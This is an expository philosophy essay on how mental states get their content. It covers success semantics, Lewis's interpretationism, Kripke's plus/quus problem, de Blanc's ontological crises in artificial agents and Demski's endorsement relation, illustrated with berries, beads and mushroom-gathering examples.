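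Strictly, *p* should be the weakest condition that guarantees this, since "*p*, and it is Tuesday" would guarantee it too. The words "any desire" help distinguish a belief about poison from one about spines. Someone who believes that a caterpillar is poisonous will leave it out of her lunch, but will put it in the bait if she wants to kill a rat. Both actions succeed if the caterpillar is poisonous. Spines would justify leaving it out of lunch but wouldn't make the bait work.

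### Berries and beads

For a detector that prompts a single action, we can use a simpler version. The detector's content is the set of situations in which that action does better than what the agent would otherwise do. If *a* is the action, *d* is what the agent would do if the detector stayed off, and U(*a*, *s*) is the value to the agent of doing *a* in situation *s*, then

content = {*s* : U(*a*, *s*) > U(*d*, *s*)}.

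The comparison with *d* reflects how people ordinarily choose. According to *Conditionals* (Mellor and Bradley, 2022), whether people act to bring about a result depends on whether they think that acting will bring it about and that not acting won't.

Suppose a detector fires at small, red, round things, and a wood contains three kinds of such things. One agent eats what sets the detector off, and another threads it on a necklace. Walking past is worth 0 to both.

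| Thing | Value of eating it | Value of threading it |
|---|---|---|
| Ripe berry | +4 | −1 |
| Glass bead | −1 | +2 |
| Poisonous berry | −10 | −1 |

Eating something is better than walking past it only if it is a ripe berry, so the eater's detector has the content "ripe berry". The threader's detector has the content "bead" because threading something is better than walking past it only if it is a bead. The same things set off both detectors, but firing at a bead is a mistake only for the eater's detector. Millikan's user-based theory requires a history of selection for the detectors to have these contents, but this account does not.

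The contents also don't depend on how often each thing turns up. If nine in ten red round things were beads, the eater's detector would still be about ripe berries, though it would be a bad detector of them. How readily the detector should fire when the agent is unsure is a separate question, because some false alarms are worth having.

The simple version has a flaw because the value of *d* can change. If the eater is lost and her only alternative is a kind of bark worth −2, swallowing a bead at −1 is an improvement, so her detector's content grows to include beads. If she has a loaf worth +5 in her bag and would eat either the loaf or a red round thing, but not both, no red round thing is an improvement, so the content is empty. It is hard to believe that packing a loaf changes what her detector is about. Whyte's principle avoids this because it depends on whether the action fulfils her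 desire for food, and a bead doesn't feed her however bad the alternative is.

One agent might do both, eating when hungry and threading when not. Nothing is both a ripe berry and a bead, so no situation makes both acts worthwhile. If the content has to guarantee success whatever the agent wants, it is a condition that never holds. Weakening it to "ripe berry or bead" doesn't help, because that condition can hold while the agent bites a bead or threads a berry.

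The agent needs further beliefs to act well. Suppose she squeezes things and smells them. When hungry, she eats a thing if her detector fires and the thing seems soft and sweet-smelling. When not hungry, she threads it if her detector fires and the thing seems hard. The poisonous berries smell bitter, and she uses soft, bitter-smelling red things as rat bait. If R is the set of things that her detector is about, the conditions for success are now

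R ∩ soft ∩ sweet-smelling = ripe berries,

R ∩ hard = beads,

R ∩ soft ∩ bitter-smelling = poisonous berries.

So R has to include all three kinds of thing. The first equation excludes the wood's sweet-smelling moss from R, because it is soft but no good to eat, and the second excludes the pebbles, which are hard but have no hole for a thread. Of all the things in the wood, R contains just the small, red, round ones.

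Each state's other uses limit what it can contribute to this one. If she also relies on her states for softness and sweet smells when she stuffs her pillow with moss, those states have to be true of moss. This answers the objection that R could include the moss if her state for softness were really about berries. The philosopher David Papineau and others have given the same answer to the worry that one action usually depends on several beliefs. We can compare many actions that share a belief, much as we solve simultaneous equations, and find the content that the belief contributes to all of them.

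The more uses a state has, the less its content depends on any one of them. Before the agent baited traps, nothing determined whether R included poisonous berries, because her sense of smell already stopped her from eating them. Each new use tied R's content less to food and more to how things look. In 1929, Frank Ramsey called a belief a "map by which we steer" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, 2019), and such a map is useful for journeys that its maker never thought of.

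This also makes the dispute about the frog seem less stark. A frog that only snaps has a state with one use, so "food" is a natural description of the state's content. A person can eat, paint, collect or throw away a small dark moving thing, so the person's visual state has many uses, and Neander's kind of description, in terms of size, colour and movement, fits it better. But in success semantics, that description follows from the state's uses.

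### Lucky successes and unexpected obstacles

An action can succeed even if the belief behind it is false. In an example from *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018), a man wrongly believes that the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because his watch is an hour fast. Defenders of the theory answer that one action based on a false belief may succeed, but all the actions a belief might lead to will succeed only if it is true. If the man tells a friend with an accurate watch that the train leaves at five, the friend will miss it.

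Actions can also fail when the beliefs behind them are true, sometimes because of another belief the agent holds. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn complained that an agent may have "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head" that could misdirect her actions. Comparing many actions deals with this, at least in principle, because it assigns conditions to whole sets of beliefs before dividing them among individual beliefs.

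In *Unsuccessful Semantics* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom pointed to failures that involve no false belief. Someone may correctly believe that there is water in her flask, try to drink from it, and stay thirsty because the flask has a hole she has never thought about or because the cap is stuck. The list of possible obstacles seems endless, and nobody has a belief about each of them.

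Whyte's answer was that people who act also believe that nothing will get in the way. If the flask has a hole, this belief is false, so the failure no longer counts against the principle. Nanay objects that the answer works only if we define the extra belief in a way that makes it useless. If it is the belief that people need in order to be motivated, it may be only that they have a chance of succeeding, which can be true even when they fail. If it is whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, then success follows by definition, and we learn nothing about what the other beliefs mean from the word "guarantees" in Whyte's principle.

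González de Prado Salas thinks the second charge is too quick, because we could still learn what an ordinary belief contributes by comparing the actions based on it. He sees a different problem with the comparison, which is that an obstacle might spoil all of those actions. Someone who believes that the water in a pot is boiling may cook pasta in it or use it to set a thermometer to 100°C. Rotten pasta would spoil only the cooking, and a lot of salt would spoil only the thermometer setting, so neither obstacle belongs to the content. But very low air pressure would spoil both, since water then boils at a much lower temperature. Other actions might separate the pressure from the content, but other obstacles might spoil those actions too. He imagines a wizard whose spell thwarts exactly the actions that an agent would ever base on this belief.

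The wizard case isn't a serious objection to success semantics, because any theory that relies on what would happen will give odd results if spells count. But the problem about pressure arises without magic. A state in an animal or a small child may guide only two or three kinds of action, which is too few to separate the state's content from ordinary conditions that all those actions need to succeed. For such creatures, success semantics may have to accept imprecise contents.

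The philosophers Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel proposed that people know implicitly that nothing is in their way. For example, someone who is successfully drinking from a flask is in a position to know that it has no hole. González de Prado Salas replies that the theory needs people to hold this belief when they fail, because its falsity is supposed to explain the failure. But a person who gets no water from a flask isn't in a position to conclude that it is intact.

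Nanay gives up the guarantee. On his version, the correctness of a state only has to make success more likely:

P(success | state correct) > P(success | state incorrect).

Ramsey had already made a similar point, writing that the effects of believing what is so are "more often satisfactory" than those of the alternatives. Nanay also limits the theory to states that directly guide a movement, such as the one that sets the direction and grip of a hand reaching for an apple. He argues that these states aren't beliefs. If you practise throwing a ball into a basket while wearing goggles that shift everything to the left, then take them off, your first throws will miss. After a few attempts you will throw accurately again, although your beliefs about where the basket is haven't changed.

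These changes let the theory handle exploding apples, but they don't fully solve Brandom's problem. Picking up the apple is also more likely to succeed if nobody has glued it to the table, yet it would be strange to say that the state guiding the hand is partly about glue. Nanay still needs a way to determine which of the many helpful facts the state is about.

Blackburn's own version considers only successful actions. Roughly, part of a thought refers to a thing if, when actions based on thoughts containing that part succeed, they typically do so partly because of something about the thing. A hole in the flask is then no counterexample, because the attempt to drink failed. But the facts that belong in a good explanation of success depend on our interests. In González de Prado Salas's example, someone who studies flight might explain a bird's success in catching an insect by the state of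 the air, while someone else might mention only the insect's path. If content depends on explanations, we need a reason to exclude the air from the content of the bird's state. Perhaps the reason is that the state changes with the insect and not with the air, but that concerns what causes the state as well as how the bird uses it.

### Where desires get their content

The values in the berry example presuppose the agent's desires, which also have content. Wanting a ripe berry is a state about berries, even if there are none nearby. The obvious way to explain this content is to reverse the principle, so that a desire's content is what the agent's actions would bring about if her beliefs were true. But then the accounts of belief and desire rely on each other.

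The method of variables doesn't remove the difficulty, because it would define the two kinds of state only as jointly producing actions that fulfil one if the other is true, leaving "fulfil" and "true" unexplained. At least some desires therefore need content from another source.

In 1991 Whyte proposed starting with basic desires, whose content we can find by observing what satisfies them. When the eater swallows a ripe berry, her hunger fades, and the next time she is hungry she is more likely to do whatever got her the berry. When she swallows a bead, she stays hungry. A hard blow to the stomach might also end her hunger, but it wouldn't encourage her to seek another. So the content of a basic desire is the outcome that both ends the desire and reinforces the behaviour that led to it.

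Whyte saw that this isn't quite right. A woman who wants real cherries may be satisfied by imitation ones that she can't tell from the real thing. Someone may also slip cherries into her handbag without her noticing, which fulfils her desire for cherries but reinforces nothing. He therefore added that the outcome must go on satisfying her however much her perception improves, which excludes the imitations because she would spit them out if her senses were sharper.

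The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi objected that what counts as an improvement in a person's senses depends on what that person wants. Whyte could answer that any finer discrimination is an improvement, but then the content of a person's desire for cherries would depend on what she would do if she could distinguish single atoms. Sharper taste might also change the desire, so that she started to want only cherries of a certain acidity. The forum comment faces much the same difficulty when it explains content by improvements that the agent could recognise.

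We could instead start with urges directed at the agent's own sensations, as thirst is directed at the feeling of drinking. Such an urge doesn't depend on a belief that the agent might get wrong. If the taste of cherries satisfies it, the taste was its object, and imitation cherries satisfy it as well as real ones. Beliefs get their content from helping the agent satisfy these urges, and more complicated desires get theirs from the beliefs. This avoids the circle at the start, but much more is needed to explain how the agent could want real cherries for their own sake or care about a stranger's health.

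### Beliefs that never guide action

Ramsey offered the chicken's belief about caterpillars as an example of one kind of belief, then set that kind aside to discuss beliefs that people express in words. He noted that a belief may lead to no action except in special circumstances. His own example of a belief, that Caesar was murdered, is one that few people have ever needed to act on.

A defender can point out that the principle concerns what a belief would cause, not what it has caused. Someone who believed Caesar was murdered and wanted to win a quiz would answer "murdered". But that answer succeeds if the quizmaster's card says "murdered", whatever happened to Caesar. To connect the answer with Caesar, we have to assume the person wants to say what really happened, and that desire is already about the past.

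Blackburn's version offers a better solution because it applies to the parts of thoughts. A person may never act on the thought that Caesar was murdered, but the part of it that means "murdered" also appears in thoughts about locking doors and calling the police. It can get its reference from those thoughts and keep it in thoughts about Rome. Harman had explained the belief about bathing in cola in a similar way. The reference of the part that refers to Caesar is harder to explain, since people mostly use that part for reading, talking and answering questions.

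The University of Alberta thesis *Success Semantics* discusses the related objection that complicated beliefs and desires seem far removed from basic ones. It defends the theory by starting with the whole set of beliefs that influences an agent's actions and adding Nanay's idea that accuracy makes success more likely. Starting with the whole set moves success semantics towards a rival approach, which assigns content to the whole agent at once.

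### Making the whole agent reasonable

David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what he would do in any circumstances, and have to work out what he believes and wants. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023) describes Lewis's solution, which is to look for beliefs and desires that make sense of Karl as a more or less reasonable person. Lewis took this to be part of what "belief" and "desire" mean, because our everyday understanding of one another presumes that people are modestly, though not perfectly, rational.

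Lewis compared the contents of mental states to the numbers on a temperature scale. We assign the number 20 to a room's temperature because relations among numbers match relations among temperatures, not because the temperature represents the number. In the same way, we assign contents to a person's states to keep track of the states' causes and effects. Content belongs primarily to the whole system of beliefs and desires, and Lewis left open whether that system divides neatly into parts. A single detector would have content only through what it contributes to the system.

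In a simplified version of the theory, P gives the probability that the agent assigns to each possible world *w*, meaning each complete way things might be, and U gives the value that the agent sets on it. After evidence *e*, the value of an act *b* is

V(*b*, *e*) = Σ P(*w* | *b*, *e*) × U(*w*),

where the sum runs over all the possible worlds. P and U fit the agent if, whatever evidence came in, the agent would choose an act whose value is at least as high as that of any alternative.

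Suppose that when something small, red and round appears, we take the eater to be 80 per cent sure that it is a ripe berry, with 15 per cent for a bead and 5 per cent for a poisonous berry. Eating it is then worth

0.80 × 4 + 0.15 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−10) = 2.55,

which beats the 0 for walking past, so her eating fits. If she squeezes the thing first and finds it hard, she becomes sure that it is a bead, eating it is worth −1, and she drops it. That fits too.

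But another assignment, which swaps ripe berries and beads in both her beliefs and her values, fits equally well. She is now 80 per cent sure that the thing is a bead, and she values eating beads at +4 and ripe berries at −1. She also takes hardness as proof of a ripe berry, and so drops hard things. All the sums, and therefore all her choices, stay the same. In general, if we rename the worlds in the same way in P and U, and leave the evidence and the acts unchanged, we can't detect the difference from any choice. A calculator's numerals can be read in two ways for a similar reason.

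Lewis recognised that fit leaves content badly underdetermined, so he added what he called principles of humanity. These favour beliefs that would be reasonable for someone who has lived the agent's life, and desires we can make sense of. A basic craving for a saucer of mud, Lewis's example, is unintelligible, as is a craving to eat glass beads. The principles also exclude contents that group things in bizarre ways, such as a desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday. They are presumptions, so strong evidence could still show that somebody has a strange craving. Elliott acknowledges that Lewis only sketched the principles.

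Elliott describes these principles as constraints on contents that are independent of functional role. So even in a theory that starts with the agent's choices, those choices alone don't fix content, which counts against the strong reading of the forum comment. A defender of that reading could say that the agent's own standards rule out the exchanged assignment, since she would not count picking up more beads to eat as an improvement. But her standards are among the states we are trying to interpret, and we can exchange berries and beads in them too.

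The British philosopher Robert Williams tries to reduce the indeterminacy by fixing some contents first. In a summary of his book *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams (2021) derives the content of perceptions and intentions from biological functions, as teleosemantics does. He then takes as basic the facts about which beliefs the evidence justifies and which actions those beliefs, together with desires, justify. On his account, the correct interpretation of the states between perception and intention is the one that makes the agent most rational. Words then get their meaning from thoughts by convention.

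If the eater's eyes represent redness and roundness, an interpreter can't say that she sees something green. But exchanging berries and beads didn't change her perceptions or movements, so fixing those doesn't rule out the exchange. The claim that it is irrational to take hardness as a sign of a ripe berry has to rule it out, and this claim concerns what evidence supports, not merely whether her beliefs are consistent.

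Chalmers, commenting on Williams's theory, notes that exchanges of this kind can be easier to handle if we take some content for granted, as Ramsey did in his work on probability when he started from certain preferences among outcomes and derived degrees of belief from them. If we already know that the eater prefers swallowing berries to swallowing beads, we can rule out the exchanged assignment at once, but we still have to explain how the preference got its content. In *Affect, desire and interpretation*, Williams (2023) adds how pleasant or unpleasant experiences feel to the facts that an interpretation must respect. He does this so that different people's desires can be compared, but it might also help with the eater. If biting a soft, sweet berry feels good to her and biting glass feels bad, a craving for glass is a poor explanation of what she does.

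Requiring reasonableness may still leave more than one interpretation. If the same evidence can justify different beliefs in different people, two interpretations may make the eater equally rational and fit her choices equally well. If the evidence can justify only one set of beliefs, the search for the most rational interpretation will tend to credit her with those beliefs, and may leave too little room for foolish beliefs that she really has. Lewis was willing to leave some cases unsettled, because he thought our everyday understanding of people is for predicting and explaining ordinary behaviour, and there was no reason to equip it for every case a philosopher might invent.

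## What the detector should become: refinement as part of meaning

David Lewis looked for the beliefs and desires that make sense of what a person does or would do. The forum comment about concept-detectors adds the idea that a detector's content is the way the detector should be, "as far as the agent can see". The best-known reason for bringing "should" into a theory of meaning comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein, whose main example is a sum.

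### Plus and quus

Suppose a shopkeeper has never added a number as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that, given what she used to mean by "+", she should have answered 5. According to this sceptic, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* outlines, she used to mean a function called quaddition:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

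x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum she has ever done fits quaddition as well as it fits addition, so her past answers don't show which one she meant. She may remember a rule for adding two heaps of beans, which is to put them together and count them all. Kripke's sceptic replies that by "count" she meant "quount", which gives 5 for any heap made by combining two heaps if either had 57 or more beans.

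The natural answer is that she was disposed to say 125 all along. Kripke objected that a finite person has only finitely many dispositions, while addition covers sums too long for anyone to read. He also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose the shopkeeper always forgets to carry, and so answers 115 to 68 + 57. If her dispositions determined what she meant, she would be correctly calculating some odd function that fits all her answers, but surely she is adding badly.

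Kripke concluded that someone who means addition *should* answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, which is different from saying that she will. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, argues that this "normativity" is a new name for the familiar fact that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use. That fact still gives us a test for theories of meaning. We ought to be able to work out how to use a word correctly from whatever the theory says gives the word its meaning.

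The forum comment seems likely to pass this test. When the shopkeeper puts 68 coins and 57 coins in her drawer and writes down 115, the drawer holds ten more coins than her book shows. She has reason to change her method, and the change would make it a method of adding. But this assumes she wants something definite, a book that shows how many coins she has. The sceptic can reinterpret that wish too, by saying she wants the book to show what she would get by quounting. So refinement can't answer someone who doubts the content of every state at once. It might still explain what one state is about if we take the contents of other states for granted.

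### Ideal conditions

The shopkeeper might accept a confused teacher's advice that made her sums worse, so not every change she would accept is a refinement. Asking what her whole community would say doesn't solve the problem. As Boghossian points out, a cow that looks like a horse on a dark night can fool 17,000 people as easily as one. If community agreement determined correctness, "horse" would therefore mean *horse or cow*.

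The usual repair is to consider only what people would judge in ideal conditions. For a concept R, we need conditions O such that

in O, if someone judges that a thing is R, then it is R.

Fred Dretske once proposed the conditions in which the person learned the concept, and other philosophers have proposed those in which the mind works as natural selection shaped it to. Boghossian sets two requirements for any such proposal. The conditions must exclude error, and we must be able to describe them without mentioning what any state means, since otherwise the theory assumes what it was supposed to explain. He argues that no conditions can meet both requirements.

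He argues that what people conclude from what they see depends on what else they believe. Suppose Neil sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and thinks it is a magpie. He may think so because he believes that magpies look like that, or that only magpies live nearby, or that the Pope is always right and has called this bird a magpie. Endlessly many other beliefs could lead to the same mistake, and ideal conditions would have to exclude them all. To specify such conditions, we would have to say, without mentioning meaning, what makes a state a belief with a given content, but a theory that could say this wouldn't need ideal conditions.

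We could try to describe all Neil's beliefs together by their causes and effects, as in Ramsey's method of variables, and then exclude the misleading ones. But if causes and effects already determine which beliefs he has, they also determine the content of those beliefs, which the ideal conditions were supposed to explain.

This argument is weaker against the forum comment than against the theories Boghossian had in mind. The commenter wrote that an agent sees how to refine a detector only in terms of its other heuristics, and these presumably have content. The gatherer can use what she knows about gills to improve her mushroom detector even if nobody has explained in physical terms what it is to know about gills. But this means the comment explains some contents in terms of others, so it can't be a complete theory of content.

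Philosophers also disagree about which idealizations to allow. Kripke thought we should leave it to science fiction writers to speculate about what people would say if they had much larger brains. Boghossian thinks this dismissal is too quick. Physicists know how an ideal gas would behave without knowing everything else about a world that contained one, and we may likewise know that a traveller who survived a trip to Alpha Centauri would call the horses there "horses". But nobody would credit a tortoise with the ability to overtake a hare just because it would do so if it were much bigger and faster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* give a stronger version of the worry, on which the extended dispositions don't exist at all, rather than merely being unknown to us.

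The gatherer could tell any two species apart if she had a bloodhound's nose and a chemist's training. It is unclear whether this shows what her detector should become, because those changes might make her a different woman, much as the fast tortoise is hardly the same competitor as the slow one.

### An alarm that is usually wrong

Even when we know which changes an agent could make, "should" can mean "should be accurate" or "should be useful", and these may conflict. Suppose a grazing animal hears a rustle. Running away costs it 1, in lost grazing, and always saves it. If it stays and there is a predator, the predator catches it, which costs 100. If *p* is the probability that a predator made the rustle, the expected cost of staying is 100*p*. Running is therefore better whenever

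100*p* > 1, or *p* > 0.01.

Now suppose predators cause 2 per cent of rustles, the wind causes the rest, and the animal can't tell the two kinds of rustle apart. Over 1,000 rustles, three possible alarms would perform as follows.

| Alarm | Correct responses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never rings | 980 | 2,000 |
| Rings at every rustle | 20 | 1,000 |
| Rings only for predators | 1,000 | 20 |

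The animal doesn't have enough evidence for the third alarm. The best alarm it can have rings at every rustle and is wrong 98 per cent of the time. An alarm that never rings would be wrong only 2 per cent of the time, but those mistakes are so serious that it would do the animal twice as much harm overall.

One proposal is that the alarm's content is what it should ring for given perfect evidence. The animal runs from gusts of wind only because it can't distinguish them from predators, and with perfect evidence its alarm would ring for predators alone. The simple version of success semantics gives the same result. If the content were instead everything that the best achievable alarm rings for, the alarm would be about rustles and the 980 gusts wouldn't be false alarms, which seems wrong.

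With perfect evidence, the conflict between accuracy and usefulness also disappears in this example. Papineau (1999) similarly treats the most important norms of human judgement as advice about how to reach the truth, and thinks this advice has force only for people who have some moral or personal reason to value truth. On that view, we don't have to suppose that the animal ought to be accurate for accuracy's sake, because it has reason to avoid predators and accuracy would help it do so.

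The example shows that "as far as the agent can see" can't mean "with the evidence the agent has now". The animal can't now see anything better than ringing its alarm at every rustle, so that reading would give the alarm the wrong content. But if we imagine the agent with perfect evidence, we have to explain why we shouldn't also imagine it with perfect aims. A wiser or more adventurous version of the cook might have taken up dyeing and wanted the poisonous lookalike for its colour, but nobody would conclude that the cook's detector was about the lookalike too.

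The best justification for treating evidence and aims differently is that an agent's present aims usually favour better evidence but not different aims. In 1967 the British mathematician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximizes expected value can't expect to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. If U(*a*) is the value of an act *a*, and *e* is what the evidence turns out to be, then

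E[max E(U(*a*) | *e*)] ≥ max E(U(*a*)),

where "max" picks the act with the highest expected value. Choosing after looking is, on average, at least as good as settling on one act beforehand. In the grazing animal's case, knowing the cause of each rustle would cut the average cost from 1 to 0.02. There is no such guarantee for new aims. Judged by the cook's wish to feed her family safely, becoming someone who fills the basket with dye mushrooms would be a change for the worse.

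So the cook can recognise better evidence as an improvement by her own standards, while she would usually reject a change of aims. This fits the comment's remark about "knowable self-improvement". But the difference isn't absolute. People sometimes want to change what they want. Good's result also assumes that the evidence doesn't change the agent's aims, but it may, because an agent can learn that it has described its aim in terms of things that don't exist.

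### A corridor with a fifth square

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep some region at a certain temperature. It understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and it can no longer tell which states it wants. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An agent could avoid the problem by valuing only what its sensors register, but then it would pursue a signal instead of the change in the world that its designers wanted.

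De Blanc's method translates the new model into the old one. Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one, and U the function that gives the value of each state in O₀. If we can find a function φ that maps each state in O₁ to a state in O₀, the agent can give a new state *s* the value U(φ(*s*)). When no single old state fits, φ maps *s* to a probability distribution over old states, and the agent averages their values, weighted by those probabilities.

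To find φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second function that translates from the old model to the new one, and looks for the pair that makes each model best predict the other. We translate a new state into the old model, use the old model to predict the result of an action, translate the prediction back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction. Then we do the same in the other direction. The two models' predictions of what the agent will sense should also match. The total mismatch is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, each of which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

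In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A computer search made ten attempts to find a translation, and the best one matched the squares like this:

| New square | Old square |
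|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right end has value 1 in the new model and every other square has value 0, as most people would expect.

This method looks for a structural correspondence between the models by matching what happens in them when the agent moves. The agent's goal and its reasons for that goal don't affect the choice of φ. This makes no difference in de Blanc's example, but it would if the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, which is one step from the right end and two steps from the left. The translation would give square 4 of the new corridor a value of 1 and the middle square a value of about 0.5. That is correct if the agent wanted to be one step from a door at the right end, but if it wanted to be two steps from a fire at the left end, it should stand on the middle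 square.

De Blanc presented the method as a first attempt, limited to small models of one kind, and suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values in such cases. The gatherer might learn that the mushroom she thought was one species is really two. Whether she should keep looking for both depends on why she wanted the mushroom.

### What a shared practice is for

Such questions often come up for whole communities, which tend to assume that they can be wrong about their own words. The philosopher Tyler Burge used this assumption to argue for what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* calls anti-individualism, the view that a person's own body and other characteristics don't fully determine what most of their mental states represent. In his best-known example, a man who has had arthritis for years comes to think that it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor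 explains that arthritis is a disease of the joints, the man accepts the correction and doesn't protest that he meant something else. So his worry was about arthritis all along, although he was wrong about what arthritis is. If his community had also used the word for ailments of the thigh, an exact duplicate of him would have had a different thought.

The doctor may also be wrong. In a 1986 paper, Burge considered how experts propose definitions and test them against examples. They take the result to describe what people were already talking about, and any definition can turn out to be mistaken. Someone who knows that people define sofas as furniture for sitting on might suspect that sofas are really religious objects. The suspicion is probably foolish, but it is still about sofas. *Intellect and Concept* builds on Burge's paper and argues that theories of concepts go wrong when they ignore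 such intellectual norms.

Wei Dai reached a similar view in the comments on *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, with an example from chemistry. Early chemists thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. If one of them had said "by 'fire' I mean the release of phlogiston", Dai thought the chemist would have been wrong about his own meaning, because he and a believer in oxygen disagree about the nature of a single thing. Dai tentatively suggested that two people share a concept if it plays "approximately the same role in one's cognitive algorithms". This is close to the forum comment, but it is only a test for whether concepts are the same, and doesn't explain why the facts about burning count against the chemist's definition.

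Someone who sees a photograph of Emmanuel Macron and thinks about his height, his desk and his marriage doesn't have to work out that these thoughts are about one man. In *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*, Schroeter and Schroeter suggest that this is because the mind keeps its information about him together in something like a file. Memory links today's file to last year's, and conversation links it to other people's. The Schroeters call the resulting network a representational tradition, and hold that its content depends on how its members would interpret it if they reflected ideally and had all the relevant facts.

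To interpret a term, we first ask what interests have sustained the practice of using it, and then look for the content that serves them best. Suppose we want to know what "free will" refers to. Some philosophers think we call actions free mainly to trace their causes to the agent, and others think we do it to assign praise and blame. If we do it to assign praise and blame, an action may count as free only if the person can reflect and isn't under severe psychological pressure. The Schroeters don't offer a procedure for settling such disputes. In *A New Interpretivist Metasemantics for Fundamental Legal Disagreements*, Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh apply the idea to lawyers, who can discuss the same topic, such as defamation, without understanding it in the same way.

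This account is closer to the forum comment than any other is. Schroeter and Schroeter write that concepts mark how our mental files "should be refined", rather than how they are organised now. The account also lets the gatherer keep a concept while changing nearly every inference she draws with it, which holism seemed to rule out. Her beliefs from her first autumn and her twentieth belong to the same file, and one interpretation may fit them all.

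But the Schroeters think content depends on more than use. The right interpretation depends on the history of a practice and on facts its members may not know, and it has to be one they could justify to one another. Their separate paper *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?* rejects the thesis that the action-guiding and motivational roles of moral and other normative words determine what those words refer to. Their account therefore supports the comment's claim that content depends on how a detector should be, but it counts against the strong reading of the comment's claim about action.

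### Refinement one step at a time

If refinement preserves content, gradual refinement should preserve it. The Schroeters discuss an apparent counterexample. According to a story from the British philosopher Gareth Evans, "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo mistook it for the name of the island, and his mistake spread. Nobody after him decided to change what the name referred to, but it now refers to the island. The Schroeters handle this by dividing the tradition into an earlier and a later part, each with its own reference.

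The Schroeters admit that no exact moment may divide the two. They imagine a man, Peter, who moves unknowingly from Earth to Twin Earth and goes on talking about "Pavarotti". At first he means the singer he knew on Earth. Ten years later his new remarks are about the singer's double, but the change didn't happen on any single day. They accept this vagueness and compare their division to the laws of ideal gases, which are useful though no real gas fits them exactly. This seems reasonable for names. For the forum comment, it means that a detector can end up on a different topic after a series of small changes, each of which seems to keep it on the same one.

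Abram Demski has defined a relation, which he calls endorsement, that helps to show what else can go wrong. He wanted it to fill out his version of teleosemantics. Alice endorses Bob's belief about X if, on learning only how probable Bob thinks X is, she would adopt the same probability:

P_Alice(X | "P_Bob(X) = *p*") = *p*.

Suppose Alice and Bob are about to toss a coin, and only Bob will see how it lands. Alice endorses his belief about it, even if he isn't perfectly reliable, because he will know more than she does. The quotation marks show that she has to interpret some state of Bob's as a belief about the coin. Endorsement doesn't have to be mutual. Demski thinks this is essential because an agent that could endorse only its own present opinions could never improve.

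Demski extends the idea to choices. Alice endorses Bob's choice for a given goal if she would copy it after learning what it was. She ranks Carol above Bob if she would still copy Carol after learning what both of them chose. Demski expected this ranking to be transitive, so that if Alice ranked Carol above Bob and Bob above Dan, she would rank Carol above Dan. He hadn't checked, and a reader found a counterexample.

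Alice has to guess how a fair coin landed. Bob and Carol have both looked at it, but Bob gives the wrong answer one time in four and Carol one time in a hundred. Dan says "heads" if Carol is wrong this time and "tails" if she is right.

- If Alice hears Bob and Dan, she follows Bob, because Dan's answer alone tells her nothing about the coin.
- If she hears Carol and Bob, she follows Carol. If their errors are independent, Carol is right in about 97 per cent of the cases where they disagree.
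- If she hears Carol and Dan, and Dan says "heads", she knows that Carol is wrong and does the opposite of what Carol says.

So Alice ranks Carol above Bob and Bob above Dan, but she doesn't rank Carol above Dan.

The same thing could happen to someone improving a detector. Suppose the gatherer first judges mushrooms by colour. She learns to ignore a tingling in her nose, because it adds no information to what she learns from colour. Later she switches from colour to smell, which is far more reliable. But her judgements by smell are wrong exactly when her nose tingles. Each change was an improvement when she made it, yet she has trained herself to ignore a sign that, combined with smell, would make her judgement perfect.

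This is a problem for defining content as the result of a series of approved changes, because the result may depend on the order of the changes. There could still be a best detector. Alice's advisers all help her with the same guess, and she does best by hearing Carol and Dan together. A defender of the comment can therefore ask what the gatherer would do with all the evidence at once, as long as her aim stays the same. If the steps also change her aims, there may be no fixed target like the coin in Alice's example.

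Endorsement has a further limitation as an account of meaning. Another reader noted that if Alice were better at chess than Bob, she wouldn't endorse his moves, even though he is still trying to win. Similarly, an expert gatherer wouldn't endorse the detector she had as a beginner, but she still wants to say what it was about. Demski replied that we can judge a weaker agent from the position of someone who knows less. That might help with chess, but it leaves open how much the expert should pretend not to know when interpreting her younger self.

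### Water and the trillionth digit of pi

Both objections to idealized judgement raised under *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* apply to the comment. Will Sawin, who wrote the post, saw a regress in defining water as whatever Bob would decide is water. Dai's point was that the phrase "the trillionth digit of pi" doesn't mean a procedure for finding that digit.

Dai's example of a tired diner shows why the second point matters. The diner asks a friend what to order. The friend works out which dish would suit the diner best and says, "You should order that." If the friend meant only that his calculation had picked that dish, his advice would be true even if he had miscalculated. So he must mean that the dish really is the best one. In the same way, when the gatherer judges that a mushroom is edible, she isn't predicting what she would think after more study.

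A defender can reply that refinement fixes a state's content without being part of it. Kripke drew a similar distinction in *Naming and Necessity*. People might fix what "one metre" refers to by pointing to a certain stick, but the words don't mean "the length of that stick". If someone had heated the stick, it would have been longer than a metre. Likewise, facts about how Bob would improve his judgements might determine which liquid he calls "water", although the word's meaning includes nothing about Bob. If a drug had made Bob call vinegar "water" even after careful reflection, vinegar would still not have been water in the sense Bob's word actually has.

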